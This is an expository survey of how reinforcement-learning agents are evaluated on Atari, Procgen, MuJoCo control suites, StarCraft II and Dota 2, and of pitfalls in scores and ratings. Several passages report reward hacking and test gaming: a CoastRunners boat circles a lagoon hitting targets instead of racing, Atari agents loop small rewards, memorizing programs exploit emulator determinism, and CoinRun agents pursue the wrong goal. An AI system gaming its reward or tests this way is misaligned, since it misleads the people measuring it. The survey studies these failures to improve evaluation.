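The human reference is also unreliable. It comes from one tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes. In Seaquest this person scored 20,182, while the beginner in the earlier experiments had scored 156. In a second set of human scores, recorded from other starting points in the games, the tester scored below random play in Video Pinball. This makes the denominator negative, so a better agent gets a lower normalized score. The formula gives −2,670% for one agent's excellent result there, but van Hasselt and colleagues list it as +2,670%. Anyone reimplementing the score needs a rule for this case.

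*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) objects that such a tester is far from the best human player and proposes world records as the upper reference. Records existed for 58 of the 61 games it considered. The median record is about 4,400% on the usual scale, compared with a median of about 200% for Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeats the objection after an agent had beaten the tester in all 57 games then in use, and gives a record for each.

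The objection is right about the word "superhuman". But a record is the best attempt by anyone, while a published agent score is an average over many episodes, so an agent can fall well short of the record and still play better than nearly everyone. World records are most useful for showing how far scores can rise above the tester's.

### Why memorized moves work, and how to stop them

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither does its emulator, so the same starting state and joystick moves always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well with an open-loop policy, which replays a stored sequence of actions without using any information from the screen.

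The Brute, the memorizing program that Machado and colleagues tested, keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried. In a deterministic game, trying an action once at a given point is enough to know its result. The program follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. It does badly in games where early rewards are scarce, such as Freeway, where it scored 1.1 and DQN scored 32.2.

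One way to discourage memorization is to vary the start of each episode. Mnih and colleagues began their test episodes with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30. That leaves only 31 possible openings, so a program can still memorize a sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, the delay makes no difference.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a harder version, in which the agent takes over at one of 100 points from a human professional's game. DQN's median human-normalized score fell from 93.5% to 47.5%. In Asterix, its average score fell from 6,012 with the usual start to 124.5 with the human starts, below the random policy's 164.5. The longer episode limit (30 minutes instead of five) and different human reference scores may explain some of the change in the median. Even with random starts, the game is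 deterministic once it is under way.

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions, the random repeats that ruined the Brute's score in Asterix, because they add randomness throughout the episode. If the emulator repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$, usually 0.25, a change of action comes exactly $k$ frames late with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper swaps $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ in this formula.) The average delay is a third of a frame, which hardly matters to an agent that watches the screen, but a stored sequence of actions cannot correct for the delays. If it contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3%.

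In Space Invaders, the Brute scored 1,432 without sticky actions and 148 with them, the same as random play in the 2015 tables. DQN's score hardly changed, from 673 to 687. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also defeat memorization, but it would hurt good players more than sticky actions do. In Q*bert, for example, one random move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can release the joystick a little early and will probably stop in time.

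Sticky actions and human starts test different things. Machado's agents had trained with sticky actions, but human starts appeared only in the test and put the agent in situations it might never have reached by itself.

### Thirty-eight days or two hours

Most of the results above come from training runs of 200 million frames, the budget that Mnih and colleagues made standard. They reported this as 50 million frames because they counted only every fourth frame, on which the agent chooses an action. Kaiser and colleagues later proposed a budget of 100,000 agent steps, known as Atari 100K. That is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, about as long as the human tester practised.

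| | Standard budget | Atari 100K |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Frames | 200 million | 400,000 |
| Playing time | About 38 days | Just under 2 hours |
| Main question | How well does the method play after long training? | How much does it learn from little experience? |

"100K" is four times as much data when it counts steps rather than frames, so readers need to check the unit before comparing results.

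Researchers working with the small budget often compared their methods with Rainbow and its relatives, which had done best with the large one. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tested whether that ranking carries over. She ran seven established algorithms at 100,000 steps. These are four of the results, as human-normalized scores:

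| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 2.7% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |

The dueling network, from 2016, estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. C51 and IQN learn a whole distribution of possible returns instead of an average, and this approach performed best at 200 million frames. At 100,000 steps, the dueling network, though older and simpler, had a median score more than twice that of any other algorithm Korkmaz tested.

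The size of a published improvement depends on the baseline. DrQ, a method that trains a dueling network on slightly altered copies of the screen images, was reported to beat a data-efficient version of Rainbow by 82%. Korkmaz puts its gain over the plain dueling network at 11%. A later reimplementation of DrQ did worse than the plain network.

Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason why a ranking can reverse. It concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For a simpler class of learners that combine a fixed set of features linearly, an existing result says that the best achievable worst-case regret over $K$ episodes grows roughly as

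$$H\left(d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K\right)$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $d$ is the number of features, and $I$ measures the error that remains however well the learner fits them. More features usually reduce $I$, but they take longer to fit.

For a small model with $d = 10$ and $I = 0.1$, the expression gives about 4,200 after 10,000 episodes and 326,000 after a million. For a large model with $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$, it gives about 10,100 and 110,000. These figures leave out $H$, which is the same for both models. Lower values are better, so the small model is ahead after 10,000 episodes but far behind after a million.

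The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, so only the experiments support the claim about Atari. They show that a ranking at 200 million frames poorly predicts the ranking at 100,000 steps, but they don't establish that dueling is the best algorithm for small budgets in general. Double DQN and C51 have slightly higher means than dueling. Korkmaz also gave every algorithm the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which may have favoured dueling because DrQ uses a dueling network.

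### The choice of games can change the winner

Few laboratories have the compute to run every game many times, so papers often report a subset. Castro compared the same two existing algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on several subsets, using five seeds per game. Which algorithm did better, and by how much, depended strongly on the games in the subset.

The 2015 tables show how the choice of games can reverse a ranking. Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards, has the higher mean score over all 49 games, 330% to DQN's 241%. But DQN scored higher on 18 of them. On Atlantis, Breakout, Centipede, Crazy Climber and Robotank, DQN's mean is 554% and Double DQN's is 482%, and someone could defend those five as a varied set of well-known games.

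The choice of games for Atari 100K was also biased. Korkmaz says that Kaiser and colleagues favoured games on which their own method or Rainbow did comparatively well. This is understandable if the aim is to see any learning at all in two hours of play, but it means that a benchmark other researchers use favours methods with the same strengths as those two algorithms.

Castro asks researchers to tune on one set of games, compare on another and report each game separately. It also helps to choose a subset of games before running the experiments. Aitchison and colleagues offer sets of five and ten games, which they chose because scores on them predict results on the full collection.

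### Levels the agent has never seen

Even with sticky actions, Atari benchmarks normally test an agent on the game it trained on. An agent that has memorized one maze may therefore get the same score as one that can solve mazes in general. To tell them apart, a benchmark needs new levels, which procedural generation provides by building each level with an algorithm.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun to test generalization. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump past enemies and pits to a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some of the difference remained even with 16,000 training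 levels.

CoinRun later became one of the games in Procgen. Procgen's full generalization test trains agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps. A version that needs less compute uses 200 easier levels and 25 million steps.

Procgen normalizes scores without a human tester, setting zero at the score of an agent trained with its observations blanked out. That score shows how much a policy can earn without seeing anything. In CoinRun this blind agent averages 5 out of a possible 10, so running and jumping to the right is enough to reach the coin about half the time. The choice of zero point changes how serious a gap looks. If an agent averages 9 on its training levels and 7 on new ones, its raw score drops by only 2 points, but its normalized score falls from 80% to 40% because it has lost half of its advantage over the blind agent.

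A small gap still doesn't show that the agent learned what the designer intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents kept running to the end of the level and often ignored the coin. They still jumped over pits and avoided enemies competently, so their skills had carried over to the changed levels, but the intended goal had not.

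The standard Procgen test cannot detect this, because its unseen levels also have the coin at the end. An agent that runs to the right-hand wall and an agent that looks for coins get the same score on them.

The training levels never showed the agent which of the two it was supposed to do, so the experiment is weak evidence of a defect in the learning algorithm. It is much stronger evidence that a good score can be misread, because anyone who had concluded from good results on thousands of new levels that the agent had learned to collect coins would have been wrong. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. A benchmark designer can likewise take any two features that always appear together in training and separate them in some of the levels.

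### A boat that scores by not finishing

The CoinRun agent learned something other than the intended goal despite a correct reward, but in the boat-racing game CoastRunners the reward itself was the problem. Clark and Amodei described this case in OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it.

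The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

Testing on any number of new levels would not have exposed this if the testers had looked only at the score. They would have needed a second measurement, such as the share of races the agent finished, much like the hidden performance function in the safety grid worlds. Machado and colleagues warn of the same weakness in Atari, where in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what people would regard as the point of the game.

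Castro argues that benchmarks should come from people outside reinforcement learning, partly to avoid faulty rewards. Atari games have that advantage over tasks that a researcher builds to suit a method. But CoastRunners was also made for human players. Its designers could use a scoring system that didn't make winning the goal, because those players already assumed that the point of a race is to win.

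### Is Atari used up?

Atari is arguably saturated. Agents have beaten the human tester on all 57 games, and by 2023 the BBF agent had passed human level on the summary score even with the 100,000-step limit. Further gains are hard to obtain, and we learn little from a new method that slightly raises an already enormous Breakout score.

Castro accepts this if the only aim is to play Atari well. But he argues that researchers want to know *why* methods work, and that a familiar set of games helps them find out. Reviewers know the games, and years of published results make an odd score easy to spot. The emulator also allows controlled changes. Researchers have made versions that hide parts of the screen, give the agent a list of objects instead of pixels, or replace the joystick's fixed positions with continuous movement. Many cartridges have built-in difficulty settings, so researchers can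 train an agent on one variant of a game and test it on another.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Average scores relative to the human tester now do little to distinguish the best agents trained for 200 million frames. Comparison with human world records leaves more room for improvement, and Korkmaz's table shows that the scores of ordinary algorithms still differ widely when training is limited to 100,000 steps. For a study of memory, exploration or the effect of one change to an algorithm, a zero in Montezuma's Revenge can be more useful than another high score in Breakout, provided the paper reports results for each game. Procgen is the better choice for testing claims about unfamiliar situations, together with at least one test that separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it.

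## Using simulated walking robots to test continuous control

An Atari agent picks one of 18 joystick actions, but a robot's motor can apply any force up to its limit. Researchers usually test this continuous control on simulated walking robots. Most of these run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. At each step, the agent receives the angles and speeds of the robot's joints and returns a torque, or turning force, for each motor. It earns reward mainly for moving forward. OpenAI Gym made six of these robots the standard set: Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid.

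### What Hopper rewards

Hopper has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and it moves only within a vertical plane. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation page of Gym's maintained successor, lists 11 observed numbers and three torques, each between −1 and 1. The reward at each step is

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2)$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a_1$ to $a_3$ are the torques. The 1 is a bonus for staying up. The episode ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright, or if any other observed number reaches 100 or −100. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

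A hopper that stands still for the whole episode earns almost 1,000 points, since the torque penalty subtracts at most three points. Reaching Gymnasium's listed reward threshold of 3,800 requires an average speed of 2.8 metres per second without a fall.

The bonus matters more for Humanoid, which gets 5 points per step for staying up. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) object that some papers had counted Humanoid as learned at a return of 2,500, although standing still earns twice that.

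### The Control Suite's common scale

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, rebuilt most of these robots in MuJoCo and added other tasks, such as swinging a ball into a cup. In the benchmark tasks, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so no return can exceed 1,000. The suite's running robot, Cheetah, earns

$$r = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(\frac{v}{10},\ 1\right)\right)$$

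and would score 500 by running at 5 metres per second throughout. *dm_control* (2020), which describes the software package around the suite, names suite-wide averages as one advantage of the common scale. Atari researchers need a human tester to get anything similar.

Tassa and colleagues ran learning agents on every candidate task and revised each one until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved it properly. Tasks that no agent solved went into a separate set. This was a sensible way to catch bugs, because learning agents are good at exploiting errors in a simulator. But it also limited the original benchmark to tasks that existing algorithms could solve.

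### Walking with 33 numbers

By 2017, most researchers trained these robots with multi-layer neural networks. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) instead tried linear policies, which compute each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. These were competitive on most of the six Gym tasks. A slightly richer policy, which first passes the observations through fixed random sine waves, beat published neural-network results on five of the six.

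Mania and colleagues simplified the learning algorithm too. Their policy for Hopper is a table $M$ of 3 by 11 weights, 33 numbers in all. The method adds a small random change $\delta_k$ to the table and runs an episode, then subtracts the same change and runs another. After trying many such changes, it updates the table:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \big[\,G(M + \nu\delta_k) - G(M - \nu\delta_k)\,\big]\,\delta_k$$

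$G$ is the return of the episode, $\nu$ the size of the changes and $\alpha$ the step size. The sum covers the $b$ changes that produced the best episodes, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of their returns. In the stronger versions, the method also rescales each observation using the average and spread of the observations so far.

The table compares this random search with two deep methods, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). Mania and colleagues read the deep methods' scores off published graphs, so those are approximate.

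| Task | Random search / PPO, 1 million steps | Random search / SAC, longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 / 110 | not compared |
| Hopper | 3,047 / 2,300 | 3,306 / 3,000 (2 million steps) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,345 / 1,900 | 5,024 / 11,500 (10 million) |
| Walker2d | 894 / 3,500 | 4,205 / 3,500 (5 million) |
| Ant | not compared | 2,072 / 2,500 (10 million) |

The best linear policy reached a return of 11,600 on Humanoid, the highest that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. Some of the gaits were odd, with the robot hopping on one leg, walking backwards or spinning as it moved.

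These results show that a weighted sum of joint angles and speeds is enough to produce a good gait, and that random trial and error can find suitable weights. A high score on Hopper therefore doesn't show that a method can learn anything complicated.

Rajeswaran and colleagues trace part of the problem to the starting positions. Gym's robots always begin in nearly the same pose, and most of the tasks end when the robot falls, so the agent practises only a narrow range of situations. Their trained walker moved well, but a slight push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. When they turned the swimmer to face another way, it couldn't turn back.

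They then built harder versions, in which the walker sometimes starts on the ground and a fall doesn't end the episode. Policies trained from varied starts withstood pushes much better. The linear policy could still get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than a neural network's. The largest sine-wave policy did best.

These results don't show that deep learning is unnecessary for control. SAC scored more than twice as much as random search on HalfCheetah. The linear policies also received exact joint angles, and there is little reason to expect a weighted sum of pixels to work as well. Mania and colleagues helped random search by tuning its settings separately for each task and changing the reward. With the bonus for staying up, it tended to find policies that stood still for 1,000 steps, so they removed the bonus during training and restored it for the test. Rajeswaran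 and colleagues conclude only that these tasks can't show which kind of policy is best, which seems right.

### Three Hoppers

Gym and the Control Suite both have a Hopper task, in which the agent has to make a simulated robot hop forward. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether algorithms perform similarly on the two versions.

| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
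| Motors | 3 | 4 |
| Observed numbers | 11 | 15 |
| Start | Upright, with tiny variations | Random pose |
| Reward per step | Bonus for staying up, plus speed, minus a small torque penalty | 0 to 1, for torso height and speed |
| After a fall | Episode ends | Episode continues to step 1,000 |
| Highest possible return | Unknown | 1,000 |

They also made a third version, Gym's Hopper without the early ending. They ran three algorithms on each version with 30 seeds. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the robot will do next. All three algorithms had first appeared in papers that used the Gym version.

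On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the Control Suite's Hopper, MBPO and ALM got essentially no reward. SAC made some progress but stayed below about 150 points, whereas the best recent algorithms reach about 500. A researcher who saw only the Gym results would have recommended learning a model, as MBPO and ALM do, but the Control Suite results alone would have led them to advise against it.

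The early ending may explain part of the difference between Gym and the Control Suite, because it gives an untrained hopper more upright starts. If the hopper falls after 50 steps, it gets 20 upright starts in 1,000 steps in Gym, while in the Control Suite it spends the other 950 steps on the ground. But when Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from Gym, only MBPO struggled, and SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. The extra joint, the reward or the random starting pose must therefore account for much of the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

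A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward from the task and instead tries to learn behaviours that an observer could tell apart. In the original paper, it learned a variety of moving skills on a Hopper whose episodes ended early. On the Control Suite's version, it learned to fold the robot into different poses and hold them. Distinct poses satisfy DIAYN's objective, and without the early ending it can use poses on the ground. The skills in the original paper therefore depended partly on the environment's rule for ending episodes.

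The study's results may partly reflect its settings, which Voelcker and colleagues took from the original papers or reference code and which suited Gym. Moderate further tuning didn't fix MBPO or ALM, but more might have. At least one method that learns a model, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper. The safe conclusion is that a ranking on one Hopper doesn't carry over to the other, even though the robot and the goal sound the same.

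### What the simulation leaves out

Gym's Hopper gets its exact joint angles and speeds at every step, with no delay, whereas a real robot has to work out its position from cameras and imperfect sensors whose readings arrive late. Hopper also moves on a flat floor, with no objects of different shapes or weights to step over or carry.

Falls also carry only a light penalty. A hopper that moves at 3 metres per second and falls after 500 steps scores about 2,000, the same as one that moves at 1 metre per second and never falls. The first loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps, but there is no further penalty for the fall, and the simulator puts it back on its foot at once. Someone with a real robot would much prefer the second. A paper presented as relevant to real robots should at least report how often the simulated robot fell.

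### Traffic under the robot's feet

Camera images are the easiest of these omissions to fix, because MuJoCo can render the scene. For *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) trained agents on images of four Gym robots and replaced the floor with video of moving cars. Scores hardly changed, apart from small drops that were clearest on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

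The agents had learned to ignore the traffic, but they were ignoring the robot as well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the entire image with random noise, PPO and another algorithm, A2C, learned policies that were just as good.

The two algorithms had learned open-loop policies, like the memorized joystick sequences on Atari. A regular rhythm of torques can probably carry a robot some distance if it always starts in nearly the same pose. Good policies on these tasks need not be open-loop, though. The images may have been too hard for these two algorithms to learn from, so they learned a rhythm instead. Without the noise test, their scores would have looked like evidence of learning from images. The test takes little effort, so anyone who reports results from camera images should run it.

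Zhang and colleagues also put the videos behind 16 Atari games, where performance fell much more. In Amidar, PPO did almost as well with a background of random noise as with the usual black one, but far worse with video. In Beam Rider, none of the algorithms learned a good policy with either noise or video. Training and testing used the same 840 videos, so the experiment tests how agents cope with clutter but not how they cope with backgrounds they have never seen.

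Newer software can help investigate the second question. *stable-worldmodel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), lets an experimenter change the background, lighting, object size or a physical property such as friction in MuJoCo and other tasks. Changing one property at a time makes a failure much easier to explain than adding a video that changes everything on the screen.

### Which suites still separate methods

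Researchers still use both suites. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) and *FlashSAC* (2026) report results on Gym's robots and the Control Suite, along with HumanoidBench, a newer set of tasks for a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid.

Researchers can no longer learn much about new methods from the easier tasks. Gym's tasks have no known maximum score to compare results against, but the best linear policy of 2018 already averaged 3,909 on an older version of Hopper, above the 3,800 threshold. Some researchers now skip the easy tasks in the Control Suite. From that suite, *WarpSAC* (2026) reports results only for the humanoid and a simulated dog, whose policy has to set 38 controls at once.

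The hard tasks still show differences between methods, even when the agent receives joint angles. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of more than 50% in sample efficiency over the strongest rival on the humanoid's running task. On HumanoidBench, its method solved 8 of the 14 tasks, while two strong rivals solved fewer: BRO solved 4 and SimbaV2 solved 5.

Benchmark names need checking here as well, because one paper may use two versions of the same benchmark. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the original Control Suite for seven dog and humanoid tasks, and a version rewritten for graphics processors for 20 others. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* modifies the HumanoidBench tasks for SAC, which could hardly learn the original ones, but uses the originals for a faster agent.

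The Control Suite is harder still when agents learn from camera images. In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents from images on 18 medium and hard Control Suite tasks. Their method matched or beat the best earlier ones, yet it averaged only 467 points out of 1,000. On the humanoid running task, no method tested in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) got a meaningful score from images within 1 million steps, and DrQ-v2, an older method, needs about 15 million.

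## Measuring strength in full real-time strategy games

The main difficulty in a real-time strategy game is an opponent who adapts, whereas the gravity and friction that a simulated walking robot faces stay the same however well it learns. StarCraft II usually has two players, who mine resources, build bases, raise armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a structure in the enemy base, with each player controlling one hero. In both games, everyone acts at the same time and sees only what is near their own side's units and buildings, so players have to scout or guess.

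The games are also long. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. At each decision, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, whereas an Atari agent has 18. Published counts for StarCraft II range from $10^8$ to $10^{26}$ choices per step, because they depend on the interface as well as the game. The larger figure comes from an interface in which each action specifies a command, any subset of the agent's units, a target and the time of the next action.

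### The StarCraft II Learning Environment

Vinyals and colleagues released this environment in 2017. The agent receives simplified images, each showing one property such as unit type, health or terrain height. One set of images shows the whole map coarsely, and another shows the area under a movable camera in detail. The agent acts through about 300 functions that imitate a mouse and keyboard. A "raw" interface lists every visible unit and lets the agent command each one directly. Vinyals and colleagues regard using it as cheating in comparisons with humans.

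The environment includes seven mini-games, each of which isolates part of the full game. These are average scores on four of them:

| Mini-game | Novice tester | Grandmaster | Best trained network, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one soldier to a series of beacons | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| Defeat groups of enemy Roaches | 41 | 215 | 101 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 |
| Build a base and train marines | 138 | 133 | 6 |

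The networks did worst on the last task, which requires many purchases in the right order. By the following year, the agent in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had outscored the grandmaster on four of the seven tasks.

The 2017 agents' competence at the mini-games did not carry over to the full game, where they never beat the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent, playing the Terran race, learned to lift its buildings off the ground and out of reach until the 30-minute limit made the game a tie. Most agents trained on the running score kept their first workers mining and built nothing else.

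### How AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained

Both systems relied on self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself and so always has an opponent of about its own strength. In 2019, each became the first system to reach its level of play in its game.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, began by imitating human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Training then continued with reinforcement learning in a league of 12 agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, tried to beat everyone. The other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and the league accumulated almost 900 saved players. In a smaller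 experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, but a version without human data reached only 149.

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against its own latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Its reward included the result of the game and signals such as resources collected. Training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ calculations per second.

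### Were the matches fair?

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Game content | All three races, official maps | 17 of 117 heroes, some items excluded |
| View | Visible units, with some details only under the camera | Everything visible to its team, all at once |
| Speed | At most 22 actions per 5 seconds | One action every fourth frame; average reaction 217 ms |
| Human opponents | Anonymous online games | World champions OG, then the public |
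| Result | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 2–0, then 7,215 wins in 7,257 games |

AlphaStar played under stricter conditions as the project went on. A preliminary version had played two leading professionals by January 2019. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) lists the later changes, which included a camera view, a tighter limit on actions and play with all three races.

The camera restriction reduced an imitation-trained agent's win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 96% to 87%. The action limit is harder to judge. It allows the agent 264 actions a minute, but one of these can select units, choose an ability and pick a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. A human's count, however, includes wasted clicks. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak rates were well below those of humans, and that loosening the limit in training made the agent slightly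 worse. The professional player Dario Wünsch found AlphaStar's control precise but not superhuman. His assessment is informed, but it is not independent, because he helped to set the limits and is an author of the paper.

The restrictions in Dota 2 affect the result more. A pool of 17 heroes allows 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million for a pool of 117. OG's players could not use most of what they knew about the other 100 heroes. Hand-written rules also decided the order in which OpenAI Five bought items. Its average reaction time was close to the typical human 250 ms, but it received information at every step that a human has to click around the map to find. The match shows that the system could beat the champions at a reduced but still extremely complicated version of Dota 2.

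### What a rating predicts

With hundreds of players of different strengths, a list of wins and losses is hard to read, so researchers convert it into ratings. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player $i$ a strength $w_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i = 400 \log_{10} w_i$$

$R_i$ is the rating on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The classic Elo system adjusts ratings after each game in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once, which suits frozen agents because their strength doesn't change between games.

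Both methods assume that one number can describe a player, which fails in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, and every pair plays 100 games. Each program wins all 100 games against one opponent and loses all 100 against the other. The fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. The true rates are 100% and 0%, so every prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

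More games would not help. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to resample each pair's games at random many times and refit the model each time. Here every resample would give the same results, so the estimated uncertainty would be zero.

If a second copy of Rock joins, and the two copies draw with each other, Paper's rating rises to 92 points above Rock's and Scissors' rating falls to 92 points below it. The model now gives Paper a 74% chance of beating Scissors, even though Paper still loses every game between them. No program has changed, but the field now contains more opponents that Paper can beat.

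Less extreme versions occur in practice. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model rated 1890, based on games against the engine Stockfish. The ratings predict that it would score about 35% and 32% against two rivals rated 2001 and 2021, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. Even without cycles, the winner can depend on whether the ranking counts games or matches. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), on a card game, gives the example of an agent that wins two matches by 70% to 30% and loses two by 45% to 55%, which gives it 57.5% of its games. A rival that wins three matches by 52% to 48% and loses one by 48% to 52% wins more matches despite winning fewer games.

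### Looking for the opponent that wins

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game that treats both sides alike, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, it is

$$\text{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi)$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average result of policy $\pi'$ against $\pi$. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every time. Choosing among the three moves at random has an exploitability of 0, but it also averages 0 against Rock, a very weak player. Low exploitability is valuable if opponents can study a system. To win a tournament against a weak field, a high rating may be more useful.

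AlphaStar's experiments show that two agents can have similar ratings even though one has forgotten how to beat some of its past versions. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and a method that mixed in games against past versions reached 1,540. But the lowest average win rate against any past version was 46% for plain self-play, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

Nobody can search every possible StarCraft II strategy for the maximum in the formula. Researchers can instead train an exploiter, whose result is a lower bound because a better exploiter might exist. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had become more robust. But the exploiters came from the same training system and may have missed weaknesses that people could find. The online matches did not test for such weaknesses, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge,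 because opponents didn't know whom they were playing and could not practise against AlphaStar. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had advised the project, said he could still spot weaknesses.

OpenAI gave the public that opportunity for four days in April 2019, when anyone could play OpenAI Five as often as they liked. Of 3,193 teams, 29 won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. The published win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that humans abandoned, some before play had begun, and without those games it is 99.0%. Four days of public play are a much better search for weaknesses than two games against champions, although most of the public players were far less skilled than OG. A longer trial would have given them more time to learn from the teams that won.

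### Rating language models across ten games

Ratings have become a standard way to compare language models that play games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind and Kaggle that continuously rates 39 models on ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. None is a real-time strategy game, but the problem of rating many players against each other is the same. Each game counts equally in the combined rating, however many matches it contributes. In the November 2026 release, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

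The system saves money by playing fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. For each pair, it divides the difference in fitted strength by its estimated error and converts the result into a confidence $q$ that the order is right. Up to $q = 0.95$, the pair keeps its full quota of matches. Above that, the quota shrinks to

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \left\lfloor T\left(1 - \left(\frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}\right)^3\right)\right\rfloor$$

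With a quota of $T = 100$, 78 matches remain at a confidence of 0.98 and 48 remain at 0.99. The system played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer.

That figure contains a counting error. In the two team games, the software recorded each match as four results. This roughly halves the estimated error, so a pair with a true confidence of 0.88 can appear to have 0.99 and lose more than half of its quota. Plomecka and colleagues report a saving of 61.9% for the eight unaffected games and a minimum of 53.3% for all ten, which is what the total would be if the team games had saved nothing. The correct figure is therefore between 53.3% and 61.7%.

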